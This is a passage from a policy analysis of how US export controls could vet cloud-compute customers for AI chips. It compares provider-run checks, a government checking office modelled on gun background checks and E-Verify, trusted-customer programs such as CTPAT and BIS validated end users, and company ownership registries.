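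If the two signs were unrelated, about five barred customers and ten lawful ones would show both, so one in three customers showing both would be barred. In practice, shell companies tend to be both new and opaque, so combining the signs would help less. Either way, the signs justify asking a customer questions but are a poor reason to refuse service.

Publishing warning signs also makes some of them less useful. Anyone can read that BIS distrusts companies formed after October 2022 and buy an older company, and an AI tool can produce a respectable website in minutes. By one account Megaspeed dated from 2015, so checking its incorporation date might have reassured a seller. Signs that cost money to fake, such as a working power supply or a long record of paying customers, should stay useful longer. The government needs to replace the rest regularly or share them through a private channel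 like FinCEN's.

Firms under pressure may avoid whole groups of customers instead of checking each one, which bankers call de-risking. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the accounts of the companies that sent them. Its regulator had faulted its controls the year before. The families who relied on the money had done nothing suspicious, but the bank could not easily tell them apart from the few customers it feared. A compute provider might likewise avoid every young company in Kuala Lumpur, particularly now that BIS has named Malaysia as a diversion risk.

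Feedback, which banks rarely get, would help providers avoid both mistakes. The analysis of the 333 reports at least gave banks feedback as a group, by showing them which patterns other banks were finding. A compute provider that referred five customers to BIS and learned that four were harmless would know which signs to trust less.

### Less contact with industry

BIS used to treat explaining the rules as part of enforcing them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* quotes Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, as saying that the agency "can't succeed by end-use checks and investigations alone" and needed companies to invest in compliance. At a conference in spring 2024, Axelrod announced guidance for freight companies that BIS had drafted after talks with the industry (The Export Practitioner, 2024).

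The government has since shifted toward punishment. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes rising fines and a slowdown in government-led training and outreach. In *Mind the Gap*, which draws on experts at CSIS and the University of Georgia, Powers (2026) also finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it emphasizes enforcement. Powers proposes steps to keep the burden on companies manageable.

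Raising fines while explaining less works badly in a scheme that relies on companies' judgment. For a company that fears a fine and lacks guidance, the safe course is to refuse doubtful customers or report all of them, as it was for the banks. A large American cloud company can hire former BIS officials to interpret a vague rule, but the foreign operators that the November rule covers often can't, and many have never dealt with BIS before.

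## Could a government office check each customer for the provider?

A provider would have less to interpret if it could send a customer's details to an agency and get back an answer of yes, no or wait. American gun dealers check buyers this way, and so do employers that use E-Verify, a federal system for checking whether new employees may work in the United States.

Nobody seems to have published a design for a government office that would check compute customers. Egan and Heim left the checks to providers, as did the 2024 BIS proposal. The closest thing in current law is license review under the November rule, in which BIS examines a customer only after somebody else has found that it has a Chinese parent company.

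### The FBI's gun check

A licensed gun dealer looks at the buyer's photo ID, takes a signed form, and contacts the FBI or, in some states, a state agency. According to the FBI's proposed rule *Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022* (2024), the FBI searches three databases, which cover criminal histories, warrants and protection orders, and people barred from having guns, and then answers "proceed", "delayed" or "denied". The dealer never sees the records behind the answer. "Proceed" means only that the search found no disqualifying record.

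The FBI handled 11.1 million gun transactions this way in 2021, for about 50,000 dealers in 31 states, five territories and the District of Columbia. SGB Media's *NSSF NICS Background Checks Fall Again in 2024* gives 15.2 million checks for the whole country in 2024. Most take minutes. *More than 90 percent of FBI background checks are completed immediately*, by the gun control group Everytown, takes the figure in its title from the FBI's report for 2022. At that rate, the FBI has to research up to a million buyers a year by hand. *NICS Reporting Procedures*, by Giffords, another gun control group, reports that checks stopped more than 110,000 barred buyers in 2024.

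The answers depend on records that other agencies send in. Federal agencies must supply theirs, while states mostly volunteer them. The Homeland Security inspector general (DHS OIG, 2022) found that the department's offices did not consistently send the FBI the required data between July 2019 and June 2021. The Department of Justice (2025) reported that every state was in "substantial compliance" in 2022, but it measured each state against benchmarks in that state's own plan.

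### When the answer comes too late

If the FBI hasn't answered after three business days, federal law lets the dealer complete the sale. The FBI can keep researching for up to 90 days. If it then finds that the buyer was barred, it asks the federal firearms bureau, ATF, to get the gun back.

NSSF's *Fast Facts* (2021), from the gun industry's trade group, counts 2,898 of these cases in 2019, or 0.01 percent of all checks. Everytown gives a similar figure of more than 15,000 in five years, so the two sides roughly agree on the count. But most checks are on lawful buyers, so it is better to compare these cases with the number of barred buyers. There are about 110,000 refusals a year, which means roughly one barred buyer in 40 got the gun before being refused.

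The best-known case is the 2015 murder of nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. Dylann Roof tried to buy a pistol on Saturday, April 11, and an FBI examiner took up the check on Monday. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI's lapse on Dylann Roof's gun purchase renews calls for stricter controls* (2015), she saw a recent drug arrest in Columbia but no conviction, so the sale was not automatically refused. The police report contained an admission that would have barred him. Michigan Public (2015) reported that her contact sheet for the county didn't list the Columbia police, so she called the neighboring town of West Columbia, which had no record of the case. She turned to other work while she waited for prosecutors to reply. The shop sold Roof the gun on April 16, and he used it in the murders on June 17.

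A slightly longer wait would probably not have helped, though critics blamed the three-day rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FBI does not appear to have established that Roof was barred until after the shooting, two months after the sale. The examiner needed a single police document but asked the wrong department for it. An office checking compute customers would have trouble finding the right document more often, because that document may be in Singapore or the British Virgin Islands.

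### E-Verify

An employer using E-Verify enters details from a new employee's documents, and the system compares them with Social Security and immigration records. If they match, it confirms that the person may work. If they don't, the employer must tell the worker, who has eight business days to start contesting the mismatch and keeps the job in the meantime. If the worker doesn't contest it, or loses, they get a final refusal and the employer can dismiss them.

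Employers ran about 43.5 million checks in fiscal 2024, The Independent reported, and the system confirmed 98.3 percent of them automatically within a day. Only about a fifth of US employers take part, because federal law doesn't require most of them to. One reason to join is the legal protection in the 1996 law that created the program. Courts presume that an employer with a confirmation did not knowingly hire an unauthorized worker, though the government can try to prove otherwise. The law also protects employers that rely in good faith on an incorrect result.

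The research firm Westat evaluated E-Verify for U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs it, using cases from September 2007 to June 2008. It estimated that about 54 percent of unauthorized workers passed, mainly by using someone else's identity, according to FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010). When a worker presents a real person's name and Social Security number, E-Verify has no mismatch to flag.

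Westat also found that E-Verify was right 96 percent of the time overall. But only 6.2 percent of the checks concerned unauthorized workers, according to Dark Reading's *Report Reveals Inaccuracies of DHS E-Verify System*, so a system that approved everybody would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Judging a compute office would likewise require knowing what share of barred customers it catches, not just its overall accuracy.

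USCIS reports that E-Verify wrongly flagged authorized workers in 0.7 percent of checks in 2005 and 0.3 percent in 2010. Identity fraud has been harder to fix. In August 2021 the DHS inspector general still made ten recommendations, covering identity verification, accuracy and capacity (DHS OIG 2021). For some documents, E-Verify shows the employer a government photo to compare with the worker's, so it is up to the employer to notice a mismatch that could reveal a borrowed identity.

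### What a compute office would search

A government office that checked compute customers would have to work like the background check for gun buyers, which searches records of people barred from buying and clears anyone not listed. E-Verify can flag names missing from its records because those records cover people who may work, but no US agency has a list of all the world's legitimate companies.

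Checking customers against the Entity List and the other screening lists would add little, because providers can already search them. The office's value would come from information providers can't see: the government's intelligence and license files, banks' reports to FinCEN, and the customer's orders from other providers. It could use a secret source without exposing it, since the provider would learn only the result of the check. If the office refused a customer in Johor, it would also refuse that customer in Jakarta. Provider-run checks can't match these advantages, which are the best argument for the design.

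The office would still have little information about new companies, companies whose ownership is recorded only in jurisdictions that keep it confidential, and genuine companies that rent chips on someone else's behalf.

The Singapore company that wants 1,000 chips could belong to any of these groups. Under the gun check's rule, the office would answer "proceed" because it had found nothing against the company. The intermediary that rented Amazon's chips for Shenzhen University resembles a borrowed identity, since a search on its name might also have found nothing. Spelling would also cause problems, because a Chinese or Arabic company name can have several English spellings. GAO found that E-Verify flags authorized workers whose names differ between documents, which is more likely to affect the foreign-born.

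If the office had no record of a customer placing a large order, it could delay the order while an official investigated. This would be unworkable for gun background checks but is feasible for large compute orders. If 500 large customers each placed four orders a year, the office would get about eight requests per working day. To catch hackers, it would also have to cover small accounts, which would mean answering millions of requests automatically. A hacker with a stolen passport would then pass as easily as a worker with a borrowed Social Security number passes an employment check.

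### If the office doesn't answer

| System | What happens during the wait | Who mainly bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gun check | Dealer may sell after three business days | The public, if the buyer was barred |
| E-Verify mismatch | Worker keeps the job while contesting it | Employer, if the worker was unauthorized |
| Export license | Seller may not ship | Seller and customer |

A late refusal does less harm with rented chips than with guns, because the provider can close the account. In three days, 1,000 H200s running at full speed could do just over 1 percent of the computation commonly estimated for GPT-4. In 90 days, they could do under a fifth of it at realistic efficiency. Letting the customer start after three days would therefore carry little risk if the customer was training a large model from scratch. The risk would be greater if the customer only wanted to adjust an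 existing model, which can take days, because nobody can recall a finished model after the customer has downloaded it. It would also be greater if the customer was a hacker, who might need the chips for only an hour.

The default also affects how hard the office works. Officials have more reason to hurry if no answer counts as approval, because a slow office then lets barred customers through and has to explain itself when one of them makes the news. If no answer counts as refusal, delay hurts only the customer. A reasonable compromise would let the customer start on a fraction of the chips after a few days and get the rest if the office approves. A simpler rule from Oregon's firearm checks would also help. According to the Oregon State Police's *Firearms Instant Check System (FICS) Program Overview*, officials who can't decide within 30 minutes must give the dealer an estimate of when they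 will. A provider holding 1,000 idle chips could plan around a similar estimate.

### Customers wrongly refused

E-Verify issued final refusals to about 191,000 workers in 2009. USCIS says about 94 percent of these refusals were correct, which implies that more than 11,000 people entitled to work got a final refusal. The appeal process can also fail. USCIS has acknowledged that a technical fault in spring 2025 may have produced final refusals for workers who had already gone to a Social Security office to fix a mismatch in their records.

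According to ATF, a refused gun buyer can write to the FBI for the reason, which the dealer never learns. The same arrangement would suit compute, because a provider doesn't need to know why a customer failed the check. But a gun buyer who wins an appeal may be refused again at the next purchase. NRA-ILA's *Erroneous NICS Denials and Delays Voluntary Appeal File* (2011), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, says this is because the FBI can't keep a record of a successful appeal. Buyers can avoid the problem by agreeing to let the FBI keep their details.

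A buyer refused because of a conviction can dispute it, since convictions are public. A compute customer would have a harder time because the evidence may be secret, and a company can't rebut an intelligence report it isn't allowed to read. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could read the report on the company's behalf, and should have to rule within weeks because the customer needs the chips now.

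Even a correct refusal warns a front company that the government knows about it. Whoever runs the front could order a few chips through each of ten companies and keep using whichever companies are approved. Banks' reports to the government don't warn customers because they are secret. An office that answers queries gives a warning whenever it refuses a customer, although it could sometimes approve a suspect in order to watch it.

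### One central file

Congress didn't want gun checks to become a list of gun owners, so the FBI must destroy a cleared buyer's identifying details within 24 hours. USCIS keeps E-Verify records much longer. Each year it deletes those more than ten years old to reduce security and privacy risks (Dougherty, 2025, *E-Verify record disposal deadline approaching*).

The gun rule would defeat much of the purpose of a compute office. If the office erased a customer's approval for 500 chips, it could not connect it with the customer's later request for another 500 from a different provider. It also would not know whom to warn if the customer changed owners. The office would have to keep a record of who is renting large amounts of computing power, where, and for how long, at least until the contracts end.

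Such a file would be valuable to thieves. A competitor could use it to work out when a rival's next model was due. If it included the ownership details that BIS proposed collecting in 2024, it would also contain company owners' home addresses. The government has a poor record of protecting such files. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Private companies are vulnerable too. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China got into the Commerce Secretary's email through Microsoft's cloud. But a breach at the office would expose every provider's customers, rather than those of a single provider.

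Limiting the file to large customers reduces the privacy objection considerably, because the file would cover only a few hundred companies and perhaps a few thousand people. Foreign governments may still object to Washington holding this information. The office could also store less, for example the customer's registration number, the provider and the number of chips, and leave passports and home addresses with the provider until investigators need them.

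### What a yes is worth

In both systems, a private firm still looks at the person and the documents, and the government checks only what the firm sends. Once the government approves a customer, the provider has less reason to look carefully, especially if the approval protects it from liability, as E-Verify's does for employers. In Johor, a provider could then miss something it might otherwise have noticed, such as an approved Singapore company's engineers logging in from Hangzhou, and the government's database couldn't detect it.

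This is the main argument against the design, and it applies more to approvals than to refusals, because the government may approve a customer only because it knows nothing about them, whereas it bases a refusal on something it knows. The office could therefore make its refusals binding but treat an approval as permission to start service, with the provider still required to monitor the account and report changes. Providers would like this less than a full clearance, and it would leave them with some of the judgment that the office was supposed to handle for them.

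## Could trusted customers be approved in advance?

A company that rents chips every quarter would give a checking office much the same answers each time. The government could examine the company thoroughly once, put it on an approved list, and let sellers serve it with lighter checks until officials withdraw the approval. American agencies already do this for companies that send freight by air, importers, and a few foreign factories that buy controlled equipment. In 2024 BIS created a similar program for data centers, but that program probably no longer exists.

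### Air cargo

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) lets airlines load freight onto passenger planes only if it comes from a "known shipper". An airline, or a freight forwarder that arranges transport for others, enters the shipper's name and address in a TSA database, which compares them with commercial business records. If there is no match, the airline or forwarder can visit the premises and fill in a form. The process verifies that the shipper is a real business at a real address, but not what it is shipping.

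For years the government relied mainly on known shipper status, and airlines physically inspected only part of the freight. GAO reported in 2005 that the central database was voluntary and held about 400,000 shippers, less than a third of the number TSA thought existed. Only the airlines or forwarders that had vouched for the rest knew who those shippers were.

In 2007, Congress passed a law that carried out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. It required airlines to screen half of all freight on passenger planes by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010, using methods such as X-rays, explosives detectors, dogs or searches by hand. Under the law, checking a shipper's identity, including against the known shipper database, doesn't count as screening on its own. A bomber could get past an identity check by taking a job with a known shipper, handing a parcel to one, or setting up a business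 and waiting until it qualified.

Freight arrives at airports on tightly packed pallets, so screening every box there would have caused long delays. TSA therefore approved factories and warehouses to screen their own goods before packing them. TSA inspects these sites, and the goods must travel to the airport under seal. Approval no longer exempts a company from screening, but it lets the company do the screening itself.

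A compute provider can monitor usage, logins and payments, though it can't inspect a training run the way an X-ray inspects cargo. The experience of air cargo is a good reason to keep monitoring trusted customers, because approval shows who a customer is, but the customer may still be working for someone else. A trusted developer could also do part of the checking, as approved warehouses do, by keeping records of its training runs for the provider to compare with the chip-hours it billed.

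### Importers

The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) began in November 2001 with seven companies and now has more than 11,000, which account for over half of US imports by value. Members include importers, trucking companies, shipping lines and foreign manufacturers. An applicant describes how it protects its buildings, containers and computer systems and how it vets its staff and suppliers. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) reviews the description, certifies the company, and later sends specialists to check that the description is accurate.

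In return, CBP gives a member's cargo a lower risk score, so officers inspect it less often, and it goes to the front of the line when they do. Companies whose practices CBP has confirmed on site get more of these benefits than companies it has only certified. CBP used to advertise that member importers were four to six times less likely to face an inspection than other importers.

By law, CBP should visit each member within a year of certification and at least every four years after that. With 11,000 members, that means about 2,750 visits a year, or 11 every working day, many of them abroad. In 2005, GAO found that CBP had visited only about a tenth of its certified members and was giving companies lighter inspections before visiting them, with little assurance that their security was better.

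GAO reviewed the program again in 2017 and found that CBP's data were too unreliable to show whether members received the promised benefits. In a preliminary analysis, members' shipments did not consistently face fewer inspections or shorter delays than other shipments. Faults in a new computer system had also altered some members' records, which made it harder for staff to track who was due for a visit.

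Neither audit established whether members' cargo is safer than nonmembers'. Comparing how often officers find contraband in each group would be misleading, because they inspect members less and choose which nonmembers' shipments to inspect partly on suspicion. A fair test would require inspecting a random sample from each group. A trusted-customer scheme for compute should include random checks of both groups from the start, since the agency won't otherwise know whether its vetting works.

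In one well-documented failure, officers in Philadelphia found almost 20 tons of cocaine in June 2019 on the *MSC Gayane*, a container ship run by the Mediterranean Shipping Company, a CTPAT member. Traffickers had recruited members of the crew, who hoisted the drugs aboard at sea. CBP suspended the company's status. The company was what it said it was when CBP vetted it, but the traffickers needed only a few of its employees. A developer with trusted status could have the same problem if an engineer let outsiders use its chips.

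Customs agencies elsewhere call such companies authorised economic operators. The World Customs Organization, which sets common standards for them, counted 97 programs in operation in 2020. The United States has agreements with the European Union, Japan, Singapore and others to recognize each other's members. For example, a European customs office can inspect a factory in Poland, and CBP takes the result into account when the goods reach New Jersey. Mutual recognition would suit compute, since Singapore could vet its own companies for BIS, but the vetting would be only as reliable as that of the weakest member agency.

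### Factories that BIS trusted

BIS created its validated end user (VEU) program in 2007 for civilian factories in China and soon extended it to India. A validated end user is a foreign buyer that can receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. According to BIS's archived page on the *Validated End-User Program*, a seller could ship an eligible item as soon as it received the order.

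BIS approved five companies in China in October 2007, and the list never grew much beyond a dozen. In 2008 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, complained that two of the first five had close links to China's military industry. GAO objected the same year that the United States had no specific agreement with China allowing officials to inspect the approved factories. One of the first five was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which Commerce put on the Entity List in December 2020 over its ties to the Chinese military.

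BIS may have been right about SMIC in 2007, since American views of Chinese chipmakers and SMIC's own technology both changed a great deal over the next 13 years. But a status that lasts until somebody withdraws it reflects the judgment of the officials who granted it, and reviewing old approvals is easy to put off.

The program was later used to spare allied companies from the chip controls. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and after October 2022 they needed American permission to bring in equipment. BIS gave them a one-year exemption, then open-ended approval as validated end users in October 2023. BIS was already removing other names from the program. The heading of Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) announces removals alongside that December's new chip controls.

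The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* withdrew approval from the Korean companies' factories, effective December 31, 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, lost its status for a factory in Nanjing on the same date. BIS said it was closing a loophole and did not accuse the companies of diverting anything. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not to expand or upgrade. It expected about 1,000 extra license applications a year, a rough indication of the work the approvals had saved. The companies then received annual licenses for 2026.

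The withdrawal went smoothly for the government. The companies had four months' notice to apply for licenses, and no factory had to close. But it was discouraging for any company deciding whether to seek the status. Samsung and SK Hynix had spent billions of dollars on factories whose equipment depended on American approval, and they lost that approval because policy changed, though they had broken no conditions.

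### The version for data centers

BIS extended the program to data centers in October 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted data centers to meet strict requirements once, so that American companies could ship chips to them under a single authorization. The departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would all have to approve an operator, sometimes with assurances from the government of the country where it was building. BIS would then publish the operator's name and sites in the export regulations, where any seller could look them up.

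Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* sets out what an applicant had to supply. Every candidate described its ownership, its subsidiaries and its ties to governments and armed forces, listed the goods it wanted and what they were for, and signed a statement accepting on-site reviews by US officials. A data center also had to provide:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it;
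- any business with companies on the Entity List or on BIS's list of military users;
- its physical and computer security at each site, and its rules on which employees had access;
- a plan showing how much computing power each use required;
- its method of controlling the identity and access of tenants, if it was a cloud provider;
- its plan for keeping Chinese-made equipment out of the building.

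The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could learn about operators' customers through these documents, which the rules for chip sellers did not require. Its *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* also required approved operators to report every six months on their stock of chips, how they were using their computing power, who their current customers were, and what each customer was doing. Operators had to tell BIS promptly about any important change, and officials could ask to see records on site. An approved operator in Malaysia would have sent BIS much the same information about its customers that a central checking office would need.

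BIS would have vetted only the operator. It would have judged whether a company in Johor could be trusted to choose its customers, then left the choice to the company. The reports would have let BIS question those choices up to six months later.

BIS does not seem to have approved any data centers this way, so the data center program's detailed design is untested. Operators had only about three months to apply before BIS rewrote the program in January 2025, and the new version went out of use four months later. The largest known sales went through individual licenses instead. In November 2025, for example, Commerce allowed the state-backed companies G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions.

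### Approved buyers under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a January 2025 rule that the agency never enforced, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from buying them. The remaining countries, more than 120 by Gayed's (2026) count in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, each faced a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Advance approval was the main way for customers to get around the quota.

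The rule split the data center program into two kinds of approval. Companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country could become universal validated end users. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES* (2025), a notice to exporters about shipping form codes, describes this as a single authorization for data centers that own their computing capacity. These companies could build almost anywhere, but had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States.

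Companies from the middle group could become national validated end users, with a separate approval for each country. Each could then buy the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, six times the quota shared by all unapproved buyers in its country.

The vetting was broader than for the 2024 version. The guidelines, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, required a credible plan or a proven record on physical security, cybersecurity, personnel, compliance with export law, and respect for human rights. New companies without a record could qualify with a plan.

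BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, but the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still listed the data center guidelines in July 2026 under *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*. An operator reading them would have found full instructions for getting an approval that BIS had stopped using more than a year earlier. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the tiers and the quotas.

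The fate of the 2024 version is less clear. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, reports in one place that BIS removed the data center "framework" from the regulations and in another that it removed the caps. The January 2025 rule had rewritten the 2024 text, so removing the framework would leave neither version unless BIS restored the older one. BIS's summary of the November rule doesn't mention data center approvals. Most likely a data center can no longer obtain the status, while the older program for factories in China and India continues with very few members.

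The November rule excludes US-headquartered companies from the new license requirement in five countries, and this exclusion now serves some of the same purpose as advance approval. It depends on where a company has its head office, and nobody vets the company first.

### Would it suit cloud customers?

BIS's program approves chip buyers. Extending it to cloud customers would require an agency to approve the company renting the computing power. Every provider could then serve that company without tracing its owners again.

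Advance approval would work best for customers that are already easy to verify. A large pharmaceutical company or an established AI developer has audited accounts, a stable group of owners and a compliance department. It may rent from four providers that each ask the same questions, and approval would let it answer them once instead of four times. Providers could then spend more time on doubtful cases like the Singapore company that wants 1,000 chips, which could hardly qualify for approval because it has no history to examine.

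An honest start-up in Singapore would also fail to qualify. How much this matters depends on how companies without the status are treated. A company that BIS turned down as a validated end user faced no new restriction and could still apply for ordinary licenses, so a start-up would lose some time. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the start-up would have had to compete for a share of a national quota while an approved rival bought 320,000 chips. Large companies can also pay for an application more easily. If the security plans and legal work cost $300,000, that is nearly 2 percent of the $17 million a year that a customer at the November threshold spends on chips, but only 0.03 percent for a company that spends $1 billion.

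Lighter checks for some customers let an agency inspect more of the others, which can help or hurt its search for barred customers. Suppose ten of 500 large customers are barred and the agency can inspect 100 customers a year. If it picks at random, it will inspect two barred customers on average. Suppose instead that it gives 300 customers trusted status, inspects 15 of them, and uses its other 85 inspections on the remaining 200.

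| Barred customers with trusted status | Barred customers inspected in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 4.3 |
| 1 of 10 | 3.9 |
| 6 of 10 | 2.0 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.3 |

The scheme beats random inspection as long as barred customers are less likely to get the status than customers in general, a condition any serious vetting should easily meet. But barred customers will try to get the status. Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss, two students at MIT, showed in 2002 how terrorists could defeat a similar system for airline passengers by taking harmless flights to learn which of them the system singled out, then sending only the others. A Chinese group could apply through several front companies, as it could with a checking office, and would lose little from failed attempts because refusal carried no penalty under the BIS program. Each front company that got the status would face only a 5 percent chance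 of inspection a year. Over four years its chance would be about 19 percent, compared with 59 percent if the agency picked at random.

An unapproved buyer could also acquire a company that already has trusted status. The sale might be legal, and the approval would pass to the new owners. BIS's rules required validated end users to report such changes, but that relies on the people with the most reason to hide them. Megaspeed changed owners around the time it became Nvidia's partner, a private form of trusted status. Ending approval automatically when control changes would remove the incentive to buy the company openly, but not the incentive to take it over secretly or pay it to rent chips on someone else's behalf.

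It would be simpler for hackers to steal a trusted customer's password. If the provider had relaxed its monitoring of that account, it would take longer to notice the theft. Trusted status, like a checking office's approval, should therefore reduce the questions a customer answers before it gets its chips, but not the monitoring afterward. Large customers would probably accept this, since the paperwork and waiting burden them more than the monitoring does.

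### What re-checks would cost

CTPAT's four-year cycle is cheap, but a customer could be sold a month after one visit and not be visited again for almost four years. A full review might cost roughly $54,000, assuming three officials each spend three weeks on it (360 hours in total) at $150 an hour, including travel and overhead. A lighter check of ownership, payments and usage might take 20 hours and cost $3,000.

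| Re-checks | Officials needed | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 large customers, full review every four years | 25 | $6.8 million |
| Same, with a light check in each of the other years | 29 | $7.9 million |
| 500 large customers, full review every year | 100 | $27 million |
| 50,000 customers of all sizes, light check every year | 556 | $150 million |

Adding the light checks is probably the best value, because it costs only about $1 million a year and cuts the longest gap between checks from four years to one. Even a full annual review would cost about 0.3 percent of what a customer at the November threshold spends, and the government could charge a fee to cover it. Checks aren't worthwhile for smaller customers, because a $3,000 check would cost more than many of them spend on computing.

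Funding may be easier to find than suitable staff. An official who reviews a data center customer in Jakarta has to understand company ownership, export law and AI training, and needs the Indonesian government's cooperation to visit the site. The agency would also need to act when reviews found problems. If it never withdrew the status, or withdrew it for reasons of trade policy as it did with the Korean chipmakers, customers would learn that their conduct had little effect on whether they kept it.

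## Could company ownership registries tell providers who the customer is?

A provider or agency that checks a customer has to find out who owns it. An organization on the Entity List has little reason to rent chips under its own name when it can form a new company in a few days and rent through that. BIS complained in the Federal Register (2025) that it had to keep publishing new rules to list such companies, while the organizations behind them could always create more.

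Many governments now keep registers of the people who own or control companies. How much these registers could help a provider depends partly on what the law requires the provider to find out, and US law has two quite different tests.

### Counting shares and finding the parent

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or through other companies, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. The test is based on ownership, not control, so a sanctioned person who owns 49 percent of a company and picks all its directors does not trigger it.

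BIS copied this test in its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. Until then, Entity List restrictions applied to a legally separate subsidiary only if BIS listed it too. Under the new rule, they applied to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organizations. BIS also made sellers strictly liable, so a seller that shipped to such a company without a license broke the rule even if it did not know who the owners were, though its ignorance could reduce the penalty.

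Under Red Flag 29, a seller that knew a listed organization held some share of its customer had to find out how much or apply for a license, unless an exception applied. The application had to explain how the seller had tried to determine the share and why it had failed. If BIS then found that listed owners held less than half, it would return the application and tell the seller that it needed no license. BIS would in effect have settled the hardest ownership questions itself, but only after a seller had discovered a listed owner. The agency expected the rule to bring in about 245 more applications a year.

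For AI chips, BIS instead asks where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, whether or not the parent is on a list. This test doesn't involve adding up ownership percentages. BIS's May 2026 guidance uses "ultimate parent company" without defining it. In ordinary business use, the phrase means the company at the top of the chain that controls the others, usually through a majority of the votes.

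### The Affiliates Rule is still suspended

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, and its notice in the Federal Register (2025) provided for the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. A BIS extension that took effect the day before continues the suspension through January 10, 2027.

In the meantime the older standard applies, but this is easy to get wrong. In July 2026, CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulations, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 744*, still included the full ownership guidelines, followed by a note that they were suspended until November 9. A compliance officer who relied on that note in December would conclude that the rule was back in force.

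### The arithmetic

Suppose that two Chinese companies on the Entity List own 30 percent and 25 percent of a customer in Singapore, and its Singaporean founder owns the other 45 percent. Under the Affiliates Rule, the two stakes add up to 55 percent, so the customer would face the stricter of the two owners' Entity List restrictions. The Treasury would also add the stakes together if it had sanctioned both companies. Under the headquarters test, the customer probably has no Chinese parent, because neither company has a majority and the founder is the largest shareholder. That could change if the two Chinese companies had agreed to vote together.

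Suppose that a listed company in Hangzhou owns 50 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of the customer. The Hangzhou company's economic share of the customer is 25 percent, but both agencies work down the chain one step at a time instead of multiplying the stakes. The holding company counts as restricted because a listed company owns half of it, and the customer then counts as restricted because the holding company owns half of it. If the Hangzhou company sold one percent of the holding company, the customer would no longer count as restricted under this rule. The headquarters test gives no sure answer here, since exactly half is not a majority. The result depends on who holds the other halves and who has the deciding vote.

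| Who owns the Singapore customer | Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Headquarters test for AI chips (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed Chinese companies, 30% and 25% | Restricted | Probably no license needed |
| Listed Chinese company, through two 50% holdings | Restricted | Depends on who controls the other halves |
| Unlisted Chinese company, 100% | Not restricted | License needed above the threshold |
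| Listed Chinese company, 49%, with power to appoint the board | Not restricted, but a red flag | License probably needed above the threshold |

To apply the headquarters test, a provider has to trace control to the top of the ownership chain and can mostly ignore small shareholders, but to apply the Affiliates Rule, it would need to know the size of every listed organization's stake at every step. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives an example in which an owner with only 10 percent determines how strict the restrictions are, because a company on BIS's separate list of military users holds another 45 percent. According to JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* (2025), companies could not comply without ownership information up to the ultimate beneficial owner.

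The November 2026 rule asks for some of both, and a provider could use a good public register for either purpose.

### The American register

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous American companies. It required most small companies to give FinCEN the name, birth date, address and ID number of everyone who owned at least 25 percent or had substantial control. FinCEN expected more than 32 million companies to file.

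Filing began in January 2024, and a federal court in Texas halted it that December. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to file, and they no longer had to name American owners. The change removed more than 99 percent of the companies FinCEN had expected to cover. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, so a later administration could bring the domestic companies back. As of December 2026, the register still appears to cover only foreign companies.

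A compute provider could not search the register. The Act opens it to federal agencies working on national security, intelligence or law enforcement, to state police with a court's permission, and to foreign governments that apply through a US agency. Banks may use it for customer checks if the customer consents. Congress would have to amend the Act to give cloud companies access. BIS could probably qualify as one of the federal agencies with access, which is a modest argument for having the government do this part of the check.

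The exemption also fits badly with the export rules. The Affiliates Rule, even when it was in force, covered only foreign companies. A listed Chinese organization could own a Delaware company that was outside the rule and did not have to tell FinCEN who owned it. If that company rented 1,000 chips in Johor, the November rule would still apply because its parent is in China, but the provider could not look up the parent in an American register.

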